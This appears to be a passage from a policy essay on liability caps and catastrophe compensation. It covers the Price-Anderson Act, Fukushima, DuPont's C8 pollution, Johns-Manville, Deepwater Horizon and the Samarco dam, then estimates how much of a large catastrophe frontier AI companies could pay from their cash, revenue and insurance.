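Even with limited liability, these companies' shareholders could lose the whole company. General Electric also made light bulbs, jet engines and many other products, and victims of a reactor accident could have claimed the assets of all these businesses. A small start-up whose only asset was a reactor would have had far less to lose.

Even so, the expected loss was tiny if the odds in WASH-740 were right. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of wiping out a manufacturer worth $4 billion, the manufacturer would lose an average of $40,000 a year per reactor, which diversified shareholders would hardly have noticed. Either the executives didn't trust the odds, or they feared ruin much more than the average loss justified.

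The industry gave Congress the same warning in 1965, 1985 and 2005, and the Supreme Court accepted its account in 1978, when it upheld the limit. But companies asking for a limit on their liability have a reason to exaggerate, and some had started building before they got one. The testimony is good evidence that large, established companies wanted more protection than limited liability gave them, though it can't show that nobody would have built reactors without the limit.

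### From public money to a shared charge

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the owner of a large reactor to buy all the insurance it could get, which was $60 million. The government promised to pay the next $500 million. Nobody was legally required to pay for damage beyond that $560 million, which was 8 percent of the damage in WASH-740's worst case. The protection also covered the companies that designed, supplied and maintained the reactor.

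Later amendments did more to help victims. In 1966 Congress made companies give up most of their legal defences in cases involving a severe release of radiation. Victims would have to prove only that the radiation had injured them and how much the injury had cost them, which amounts to strict liability.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with a charge on reactor owners. If an accident did more harm than the damaged plant's insurance could cover, owners would have to pay up to $5 million for each large reactor they had. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the charge could raise $400 million. Insurance had risen to $160 million, so the two covered the full $560 million limit without public money. After that, each new large reactor raised the limit, and in 1988 Congress increased the charge to up to $63 million per reactor.

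| Money available after one accident, $ million | 1957 | 1982 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 60 | 160 | 500 |
| Charge on reactor owners | 0 | 400 | 15,760 |
| Government | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 560 | 560 | 16,260 |

The 2025 amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners would pay up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, plus a surcharge of 5 percent if that was not enough. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so paying the full amount could take almost seven years. If the money ran out, Congress would decide whether to provide more, but the Act doesn't specify a source for it.

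The total changes with the number of reactors. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and the restarts would add about $500 million to the total.

Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended extending the Act for only ten years, mainly because companies were starting to introduce new kinds of reactor. In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to 31 December 2065. Reactors licensed before then will keep their protection for as long as they operate.

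The smallest reactors, those under 100 megawatts, need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government still pays for further harm up to the old limit of $560 million. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. One policy would cover all six, and their owner would pay nothing towards accidents at other plants.

### How large is the subsidy?

Critics of the Act say that the limit is a subsidy because it spares owners the full cost of the worst accidents. Estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than 30. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 rules. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation and reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor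 per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

The estimates vary because too few severe accidents have happened for anyone to know how likely they are or how much harm they would do. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core at 5 percent over ten years. If that figure covers all 94 reactors then operating, the chance is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. In the plants' own models, the most extreme accident would cost outsiders between $6 billion and $57 billion, depending on the plant.

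If one core accident in ten did $57 billion of harm to outsiders and the rest did very little, the harm above today's limit would average about $210,000 per reactor per year. If every core accident did $200 billion of harm, the average would be nearly $10 million. Neither figure includes the value of certainty to companies that fear ruin. That certainty seems to have mattered most to companies in the 1950s.

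Both figures also compare the limit with full payment of damages, which no ordinary company could make even without the Act. Victims of a large accident may receive more under Price-Anderson than under ordinary limited liability, because the Act requires the other reactor owners to contribute.

Limiting liability may also give a plant's owner less reason to prevent accidents. Once its insurance has run out, the owner of a single reactor would pay at most $166 million towards the harm from its own accident, the same as the owner of a single reactor that had no part in it. In its 1978 decision, the Supreme Court responded to this kind of objection that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest financial loss.

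### Three Mile Island

An accident tested the Court's argument less than a year later, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979. The insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not spend. The families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

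In 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund, as InsuranceNewsNet's *In Quake's Wake, Revelations About Nuclear Insurance* reports. Courts rejected about 2,000 claims of illness because the plaintiffs couldn't show that radiation had caused it. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had spent $71 million, including $29 million on legal and other expenses. The plant had $140 million of cover, so the other reactor owners paid nothing. The regulator decided that too little radiation had escaped to trigger the 1966 rule, so the companies kept their usual legal defences.

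Cleaning up the plant itself took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the insurers spent on outsiders' claims. The owner, General Public Utilities, had only $300 million of property insurance and stopped paying dividends. The regulator now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up each site.

The accident supports the Supreme Court's view that owners have a strong reason to protect their own plant. But the reactor building contained most of the radioactive material. If the building had failed, the harm to outsiders could have far exceeded what the owner had to lose.

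### Inspections by insurers and rivals

The shared charge gives each owner a reason to care about other companies' reactors. A company with 20 reactors would owe up to $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Yet the charge existed for several years before the owners set up a serious system for checking on one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, when they feared that another accident could shut down the whole industry.

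The institute sends teams to inspect plants, including engineers from rival companies, and grades what they find. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described how it put pressure on the worst performers by embarrassing their chief executives in front of their peers. In 1987 the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept in the control room. The institute blamed the company's senior management, and its two top executives soon left. The charge probably strengthens this system, but the timing suggests that fear of closure did more to create it.

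The insurers' pool also has some influence over safety. It sets each plant's premium based on the reactor's type, size and location, how well the building would contain a release, and the plant's operating record. It holds about three-quarters of the premium in reserve for ten years, then refunds part of that money, depending on claims across the industry. Arceneaux and colleagues report that owners got back 62 percent of the reserve payments they made between 1957 and 2008.

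Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. The pool's premiums are probably too low to do much to prevent accidents. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, so even doubling it for a bad record would hardly affect the cost of running the plant. The premium usually depends most on size and location, which an owner can't change once the plant is built. The pool's power to refuse cover matters more, because a large reactor must have insurance to keep its licence.

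The government had even less influence when it provided the protection itself. It set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so a nuclear company could reduce its fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running it more safely. Trout (2024) notes this formula in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, which proposes a similar scheme for AI developers, but with fees based on risk.

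### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan's 1961 law made the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for all the harm from an accident and freed its suppliers from liability. By 2011 operators also needed ¥120 billion (a little over $1 billion) of insurance or similar security for each large plant. The law exempted operators from liability for accidents caused by an exceptionally severe natural disaster, but the government refused to apply that exemption to Fukushima.

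On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. In late 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion, about $160 billion at the time: ¥9.2 trillion for compensation, ¥8 trillion for dismantling the plant, and ¥6.2 trillion for cleaning the surrounding land and storing contaminated soil. Other totals differ because they cover different costs and use different exchange rates.

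TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion on the day of the earthquake and had lost 93 percent of that value by June 2011. Even if victims had received the company's full market value from before the accident, it would have covered only about 15 percent of the eventual cost. The financial security TEPCO was required to hold would have covered about 0.5 percent.

The government kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy by setting up a fund that gives the company money for compensation and clean-up. In 2023 it raised the limit on this support to ¥15.4 trillion. TEPCO is supposed to repay most of it from future profits, with contributions from the other nuclear utilities, which can pass much of the cost to their customers. Japan therefore has a charge shared among utilities, like the American one, but created it after the accident. Taxpayers pay the interest and the cost of storing contaminated soil.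 The government hopes to recover the ¥4 trillion cost of decontamination by selling TEPCO shares.

In 2012 the state also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in return for just over half of the votes. The existing shareholders lost control and their dividends, but they kept shares they could still sell. TEPCO's lenders avoided the losses that bankruptcy would probably have caused.

In 2012, some TEPCO shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion. No individual could have paid more than a tiny fraction of that. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 because it found that the executives had lacked sufficient reason to foresee such a large tsunami. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

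Capped losses may also have made TEPCO careless. In 2008 its engineers used a government earthquake assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, far higher than its defences could withstand. Executives asked for more research and did not build a higher sea wall. If an effective wall had cost ¥50 billion, shareholders, who had ¥3.4 trillion at stake, would have gained from it only if it cut the chance of disaster by about 1.5 percentage points or more. Society stood to lose ¥23.4 trillion, so it would have gained from a cut of as little as about 0.2 points.

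The government assessment estimated that any one stretch of that coast had about a 6 percent chance of such an earthquake over 30 years. If the executives had believed that estimate, they should have wanted the wall even if they cared only about shareholders. Their doubts about the estimate therefore explain the decision better than the cap on shareholders' losses does.

### What Congress got in return for the limit

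The Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for an American accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors, at $47.8 billion. That is less than a third of what Japan expects to spend, although the Japanese total includes dismantling the plant, which Price-Anderson doesn't cover. But the limit is much more than TEPCO was worth, and victims' claims would not depend on one company surviving.

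The original terms were much worse for the public than the later ones, because the government took on most of the risk and victims in many states still had to prove fault. The terms improved only as Congress added strict liability for severe accidents and made the industry replace the public money with its own. Companies also had to accept regular inspections, but the licensing law would have required those even without the limit on losses.

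Congress could set these conditions because the companies wanted protection and needed a licence. A legal limit on liability can therefore leave victims better off if the government uses it to secure money that a single company would not have. In Japan, where liability was unlimited, victims could claim full compensation from TEPCO, but the company could pay only with the state's financial support.

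## Who paid when companies in other industries caused large harm?

Few governments decide before an accident who will pay for it, though the United States did for nuclear power. Victims usually have to discover what harmed them, prove it in court, and find somebody responsible who still has money. DuPont paid its victims decades late, and Johns-Manville went bankrupt. BP paid hundreds of times the legal cap on damages, and an English court held the mining company BHP liable for the collapse of a dam that belonged to a company it half owned.

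### DuPont and C8

From 1951 to 2013, a DuPont plant in West Virginia that made the non-stick coating Teflon released a chemical called PFOA, or C8, into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills. About 70,000 people lived in the six nearest water districts. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used company documents from the victims' lawsuits to work out whether DuPont's shareholders could expect to gain from the pollution. They first circulated the calculation in 2017.

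By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and by the end of the 1970s the company knew that it built up in people's bodies. In 1981 DuPont monitored the babies of seven pregnant women who worked with C8, and two of the babies were born with eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water nearby, and tests found C8 in it.

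That May, senior managers met to choose between giving up C8, burning the waste in an incinerator, and carrying on as before. Giving up C8 would have put $100 million to $200 million of profit a year at risk. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They carried on as before, and the company more than doubled its production of C8.

Shapira and Zingales converted each cost into its value in 1984, because a company can meet a bill due in 30 years by investing a much smaller sum today. On this basis, the incinerator would have cost $18.8 million, and the damage to health came to at least $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearby. The incinerator would have been worthwhile for society even if it prevented only a tenth of that damage.

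The owners' calculation depended on the penalties, not the damage. The table shows DuPont's main payments up to 2017 and their value in 1984, discounted at the 9.8 percent interest rate that Shapira and Zingales used.

| Payment | Year | Amount, $ million | Value in 1984, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement over drinking water | 2005 | 107 | 15 |
| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | 350 | 49 |
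| Settlement with the federal regulator | 2005 | 16.5 | 2 |
| Settlement of 3,500 personal injury suits | 2017 | 670 | 31 |
| Total | | 1,144 | 97 |

Shapira and Zingales rounded the total to $100 million. If π is the probability that DuPont would be caught, its owners could expect to gain from doing nothing as long as

π × $100 million < $18.8 million

which means a probability below about 19 percent. If the same payments had all fallen due in 1984, polluting would have stopped being profitable at a probability of less than 2 percent. The delay therefore made a great difference. The $350 million is the estimated value of what DuPont agreed to finance, so its true cost may have been lower. Without it, the break-even probability would rise to about 39 percent, which strengthens the conclusion.

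Nobody knows what probability the managers had in mind, but they had good reason to think it was low. When the regulator offered a partial amnesty in 1991, chemical companies sent in 11,000 reports of possible risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Shapira and Zingales also argue that DuPont was caught only through four unlikely events:

- A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a local farming family's case.
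- DuPont's own lawyer had written damaging emails without realising that the other side could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a poison to claim the cost of medical tests before they fell ill.
- The victims' lawyers used settlement money to pay residents to join a huge health study.

If each of the four had a 50 percent chance of happening, the chance of all of them happening was about 6 percent. This argument is weaker than the rest, because victims might have caught DuPont some other way. An employee of 3M, which supplied the chemical, did warn the regulator about it.

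The managers may also have believed that C8 was safe in small amounts, since a memo about the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that it was. But when the company's scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

The cap on shareholders' losses did not affect this calculation, because DuPont could easily have paid the full penalty. The 2017 settlement was about 1 percent of DuPont's market value, and DuPont shared the cost with Chemours, a company it had created in 2015 to take over the business that used C8. The people in charge in 1984 lost even less. By 2003, when the press began to cover the story seriously, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired.

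The payments continued in 2026. In June, Chemours agreed to pay $450 million over pollution in three states, but the deal left open DuPont's own liability for past violations, according to Fortune (2026). In August, a judge approved a $2 billion settlement between New Jersey and DuPont and related companies over other plants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Federal court approves settlements that will pay New Jersey $2.5 billion* (2026). Chemours will make half of the settlement payments and DuPont 35.5 percent, under an earlier agreement that Manufacturing Dive describes. These sums would hardly have worried a manager in 1984, because at 9.8 percent interest, $2 billion paid in 2026 was worth about $39 million then.

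### Johns-Manville and asbestos

Johns-Manville, later called Manville, was once the largest American producer of asbestos, a mineral fibre used as insulation. In 1935 its lawyer agreed with the head of another asbestos company that asbestosis, a lung disease, should receive "the minimum of publicity". In 1949 a company doctor advised against telling workers whose X-rays showed early damage, as long as they still felt well. The company did not put warning labels on its insulation until 1964.

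Because asbestos diseases take decades to develop, people did not sue in large numbers until the 1970s. Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, with about 16,500 suits against it and tens of thousands more expected. It was still worth more than $1 billion on paper, so it filed more because of future claims than because it was short of cash.

Under a plan that took effect in 1988, a trust took over the personal injury claims. Its planners expected it to receive about $2.5 billion over 26 years and to face no more than 100,000 claims. It paid the first claimants in full and ran short of cash within two years. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a new plan to pay 10 percent of each claim's value. The rate has since fallen to about 5 percent. The trust's standard value for a claim of mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, is $350,000, so a claimant receives a little under $18,000.

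By 2026 the trust had paid more than $5 billion to over a million people, according to Motley Rice, a law firm that represents asbestos victims. Most of them received between 5 and 10 percent of the value of their claims, so the claims were probably worth tens of billions of dollars in total. Part of the shortfall arose because the trust paid the first claimants in full, which left less for people who fell ill later.

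Manville's shareholders lost most, but not all, of the company. A 1990 settlement let the trust increase its holding to 80 percent of the common stock. The company also planned to pay $650 million in special dividends, with $520 million going to the trust and $130 million to the other shareholders. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called the $130 million a windfall. An appeals court later overturned the settlement, but in December 1992 the company paid all its shareholders a dividend of $1.04 a share, according to an account published by JM Retirees (1993).

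Shareholders are supposed to come last in a bankruptcy, but here they received something even though victims were not paid in full. This can happen because a reorganisation is partly a negotiation, and shareholders can delay it if they get nothing. The trust also needed the business to survive. When Berkshire Hathaway bought the company in 2001 for about $2 billion, most of the money went to the trust.

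Earlier shareholders did even better, because they had collected dividends for decades before the claims arrived. The Sacklers had to return some of what they took out of Purdue Pharma, but Manville's former shareholders were too numerous and scattered for victims to pursue.

### BP and Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Hours before the explosion, BP's managers on the rig and Transocean's crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. The project was already weeks behind schedule and tens of millions of dollars over budget.

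Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, BP had to pay the whole cost of cleaning up the oil, but its liability for other economic and environmental damage was capped at $75 million. By mid-2016, BP put its total cost from the spill at $61.6 billion before tax. That total includes the clean-up and several billion dollars in fines, which the cap never covered, but it also includes many billions paid to fishermen, hotels, local governments and others whose claims the cap might have limited.

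BP gave up the cap for several reasons. The cap would not have applied if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule, and in 2014 a judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. Its executives were also under great political pressure, and after meeting President Obama in June 2010 they agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. BP had a large American business to protect and needed the government's permission to keep drilling in the Gulf. A company with one well and no plans to drill another would have had much less reason to agree.

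The harm is easier to estimate than in the DuPont and Manville cases. Economists led by Richard Bishop asked American households how much they would pay to prevent a similar spill, and put the damage to nature at $17.2 billion. BP's settlement with the federal and state governments included $8.8 billion to restore the Gulf, payable over 15 years, according to the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council. The Deepwater Horizon Trustees' *2025 Annual Reports* (2026) show that the trustees, the government agencies that spend this money, had put $3.34 billion into 384 plans and projects by the end of 2025. If we add the payments for lost income and property, BP probably paid for most of the harm.

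BP's shares lost more than half their value in about ten weeks, though they later recovered part of it. The company cancelled three quarterly dividends and sold oil fields and other assets. Taxpayers bore part of the $61.6 billion cost, because BP could deduct much of it from its taxable profits. After tax, the cost to BP was about $44 billion.

The spill is poor evidence that capped losses cause accidents. BP was worth roughly $180 billion, so its shareholders had a lot to lose. If they had expected a blowout to cost $60 billion, they would have wanted a $10 million precaution even if it cut the chance of a blowout by only 1 in 6,000. The people on the rig were under pressure to finish quickly, and they misjudged the danger.

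### BHP and the Samarco dam

The Fundão dam in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais held back waste from an iron ore mine. It collapsed on 5 November 2015, killing 19 people, burying villages and polluting the Doce river all the way to the Atlantic. Samarco owned the mine, and BHP and the Brazilian miner Vale each owned half of Samarco.

Under limited liability alone, BHP could have lost no more than its stake in Samarco, which it wrote down to zero. But Brazilian authorities also pursued Samarco's two parent companies, BHP and Vale. In October 2024 all three companies agreed to a settlement worth 170 billion reais (about $30 billion), including 38 billion reais already spent. Most of the rest is payable over 20 years. Samarco has the main duty to pay, and BHP and Vale must each cover half of whatever it can't.

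More than 600,000 people, along with businesses and local governments, sued BHP separately in London, where one of its two parent companies was based at the time of the disaster. They claimed up to £36 billion. On 14 November 2025 the High Court held BHP liable under Brazilian law. That law makes anyone directly or indirectly responsible for an activity that damages the environment pay for the damage, whether or not they were careless. The judge found BHP responsible because it controlled Samarco together with Vale and had taken part in its activities.

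She also found BHP at fault. Seepage and cracks had made a collapse foreseeable, but Samarco kept raising the dam. BHP argued that it was a separate company that did not run the mine, and that the Brazilian settlement was the right way to compensate victims.

The judge left the amount of damages to a later trial, and BHP sought permission to appeal. She also upheld agreements in which many claimants had given up further claims in return for compensation in Brazil, which should reduce the final cost. BHP's shareholders can probably bear that cost, since the company is worth more than $100 billion.

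### Why some victims recovered more than others

| | DuPont | Johns-Manville | BP | BHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people at the company knew | By 1984, that a toxic chemical was in local tap water | By the 1930s, that asbestos caused lung disease | Hours before, a test result that should have stopped work | Signs that made a collapse foreseeable, according to the judge |
| Estimated harm | At least $369 million in 1984 value, for health alone | Probably tens of billions of dollars | 11 deaths, $17.2 billion of damage to nature, and lost income | 19 deaths; claims of up to £36 billion in London |
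| Amount paid | About $1.1 billion by 2017, worth $97 million in 1984 | More than $5 billion from the trust | $61.6 billion before tax by 2016 | Part of a $30 billion settlement; London damages undecided |
| Shareholders' loss | About 1 percent of market value in the largest settlement | About 80 percent of the company | More than half the share value at first, partly recovered | The Samarco stake and part of the settlement |

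BP's victims were well compensated mainly because the company was so large. A company with only Manville's net worth could have covered less than 2 percent of BP's eventual bill, not counting any insurance. Transocean, which owned the rig, asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million under an 1851 law. It later agreed to pay the government $1.4 billion in fines and penalties, a small fraction of what BP paid.

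DuPont's size helped its neighbours much less, because they did not know for decades that anyone had harmed them. The delay reduced the cost to DuPont's shareholders by making the eventual payments worth less in 1984 money and by giving shareholders many years to sell their shares. BP's shareholders had almost no time to sell, because news of the spill spread worldwide within days.

A long delay also makes the cause harder to prove. Nobody doubted where the oil in the Gulf or the mud in the Doce river came from. Asbestos causes nearly all mesothelioma, so victims mainly had to show which company's products they had used. But kidney cancer has many causes, and DuPont's neighbours could link their illnesses to C8 only after the health study. The illness claims after Three Mile Island failed because the claimants lacked evidence linking their illnesses to the accident.

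The law on owners mattered most in the Samarco case, because Samarco was too small to pay for the harm it caused. Under the American rule from the *Bestfoods* case, victims would have had to pierce the corporate veil or show that BHP itself ran the dam. The broader Brazilian rule let them hold a parent liable if it shared control. But the rule did not extend to BHP's own shareholders, who kept their limited liability.

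The Brazilian rule gives a parent company with much to lose a reason to supervise its ventures more carefully. But the parent might also avoid part-owning dangerous companies and leave them to owners with less money, similar to the shift Ringleb and Wiggins described.

None of these cases shows what happens when the harm exceeds the wealth of even the richest owner. BP's bill was about a third of the company's value before the spill. BP could not have paid a bill ten times as large, even with a clear cause and a strict law.

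### What famous disasters leave out

We know about these companies because they caused disasters, so we can't tell from their histories how often capped losses lead to disaster. Suppose 1,000 companies could not pay for their worst possible accident and another 1,000 could, and each company has a 1 percent chance of having that accident. We would expect about ten disasters in each group. Someone who studied only the ten in the first group would find owners with little to lose in every case, and might blame the cap on their losses even though it made no difference.

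To find out whether the cap matters, researchers have to include companies that had no accident, as Akey and Appel did with polluting plants. Such comparisons work for common harms like toxic waste but are much harder for catastrophes. If each of 100 companies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, there may be no disasters among them in a decade.

Famous cases can also make harm look rarer than it is. DuPont polluted for about half a century before outsiders began to learn of it, and other companies may have done similar damage that nobody has traced to them. Lawyers have more reason to pursue a company that has money. A small firm that pollutes a town and then closes may never have to hand over its documents, so the best-documented cases are often ones where someone could afford to pay.

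Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was among the companies least likely to pollute this way. It had a reputation for long-term thinking and could easily afford an incinerator. If polluting could be profitable for DuPont, it could probably be profitable for companies with less to lose. Shapira and Zingales make no claim about how common such pollution is, and a single case couldn't show it.

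## How much of a catastrophe could a frontier AI company pay for?

BP could pay most of the bill for its oil spill because it was worth about $180 billion. Investors now value Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion each, which would cover a much larger disaster if the companies kept that value. But most of it is an estimate of future profits, which victims can't collect if the disaster ruins the business.

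### What the companies have and owe

Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Its listing and the private share sale raised about $118 billion in November, before fees. The total is roughly $250 billion, less whatever it has spent since September. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

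OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, although part of Amazon's $50 billion contribution depended on later conditions. It raised another $15 billion in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June, according to a report by Andrew Moran. SpaceX's profit and capital spending for the third quarter come from Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off*, and the figures for Google's parent Alphabet and for Meta come from their annual results for 2025.

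| Company | Money available | Demands on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $250 billion, including November's share sales | $70.7 billion due by September 2027, and most of the rest of $900.9 billion by 2045 |
| OpenAI | $137 billion raised or promised in 2026, before losses | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Alphabet | $127 billion at the end of 2025, and a yearly profit of $132 billion | Capital spending of $91 billion in 2025 |
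| Meta | $82 billion at the end of 2025, and a yearly profit of $60 billion | Capital spending of $72 billion in 2025 |
| SpaceX | $85.7 billion raised in June 2026, and a quarterly profit of $4.4 billion | Capital spending of $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |

At the end of June, Anthropic held more cash than any company except Google, Berkshire Hathaway and some banks, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. But it may soon spend that cash. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year.

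These contracts could also reduce what victims receive. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it doesn't use. About $214 billion of its commitments are less firm, because they depend on conditions such as financing or allow early termination. If Anthropic went bankrupt, it could stop buying computing power, but the suppliers could claim damages for breach of contract and would generally rank equally with victims for payment.

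Suppose Anthropic had $250 billion left, victims had claims of $1 trillion and suppliers had claims of $400 billion. Both groups would receive about 18 cents on the dollar, so the victims would get $179 billion instead of $250 billion. Suppliers would claim less if they could sell the capacity to somebody else, but that would be difficult if the disaster had led governments to restrict every AI company.

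Some of Anthropic's lenders have protected themselves against its failure. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of what is still owed, Broadcom will cover the difference, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. This guarantee gives the lenders less reason to worry about an accident at Anthropic and Broadcom more, although Broadcom's loss is also capped, like those of the lenders in Simkovic's argument.

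### Why market value is a poor guide

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. It reflects what investors would pay today for small pieces of the company, while they expect it to prosper. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed Anthropic's market value as $1.27 trillion on its first day of trading. Moran's figure was about $2 trillion because he used a higher price from earlier that day and included shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

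The share price can also fall quickly without any disaster. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on the first day, fell to $73.85 the following week and then recovered to more than $110, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic a Millionaire-Maker Stock at These Valuations?* (2026). The fall erased more than $500 billion of market value, about twice the company's cash.

A company could try to raise money by selling new shares. But if it owed more than it was worth, much of the new investors' money would go to the victims, and they would get little in return for it. Investors would buy only if they expected the business to recover and the claims to stay manageable. TEPCO's shares lost 93 percent of their value within three months of the Fukushima accident, so selling new ones would have raised very little.

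A profitable company can pay over time, as BP did. If Alphabet kept earning what it earned in 2025 and gave half of it to victims for 15 years, they would receive about $1 trillion. That would be worth considerably less in today's money, and Alphabet could pay it only if customers and governments let the company keep operating.

Market value is a better measure of what owners have to lose. If an accident did $1 trillion of harm and bankrupted Anthropic, victims might collect only a quarter of that amount, but shareholders would lose about $1.3 trillion. Shareholders would therefore have at least as much reason as society to prevent the accident. If the harm were $16 trillion, they would have about 8 percent as much reason as society.

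Victims can also receive some of a company's remaining market value. Manville's trust took 80 percent of the company's stock, which was worth something because people still wanted its products. An AI company's shares would be worth much less to victims if the government had banned its models.

### A hurricane, a blackout and a pandemic

Nobody knows how much an AI catastrophe would cost, but other disasters give a sense of scale. Hurricane Katrina did about $200 billion of damage in 2005, in today's prices. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined a cyberattack that cut off electricity to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States, some of them for weeks. They estimated it would cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated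 Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly half in lost output and the rest in deaths and illness.

The table shows how much of each loss a company could pay if a court held it liable for the full amount and all its money went to the victims. The last column is for a company like Alphabet that stayed in business and paid over many years.

| Loss | Subsidiary with $500 million | Start-up with $2 billion | Company with $250 billion | Company able to pay $1 trillion over time |
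|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane, $200 billion | 0.25% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Extreme blackout, $1 trillion | 0.05% | 0.2% | 25% | 100% |
| Pandemic, $16 trillion | 0.003% | 0.01% | 1.6% | 6% |

A young AI company may become judgment-proof after only a few billion dollars of harm. Investors valued Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion when it had just raised $2 billion. Trout notes that such companies' main assets are algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff. Algorithms are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and the staff can leave, especially in California, where courts don't enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

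A subsidiary can become judgment-proof even sooner. Under the *Bestfoods* rule, its parent would usually owe nothing more unless the parent itself ran the dangerous activity. An AI subsidiary often depends on its parent for money, data centres and important decisions, and that dependence would help the victims' case. But a parent that expected a lawsuit could try to keep its managers out of those decisions.

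Trout used AI companies' finances in mid-2025 to assess whether they could pay a $20 billion liability. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could, but that many start-ups probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have had to raise more money after an accident. Anthropic's annual revenue was then about $2 billion and its valuation about $60 billion. It now has more than $200 billion in cash, so it could easily pay.

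He also thought xAI was less likely to be judgment-proof than the other start-ups, partly because Elon Musk, then worth $374 billion, was backing it. But limited liability would normally keep victims from collecting from Musk's personal fortune.

### What insurance would add

Insurance can pay victims even when the company has nothing left, but only up to roughly the $20 billion in Trout's test. A company would have to combine several policies to get that much. In 2023, all American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expected to pay out. The extreme blackout would use up nearly all of it, leaving very little for unexpected losses from hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

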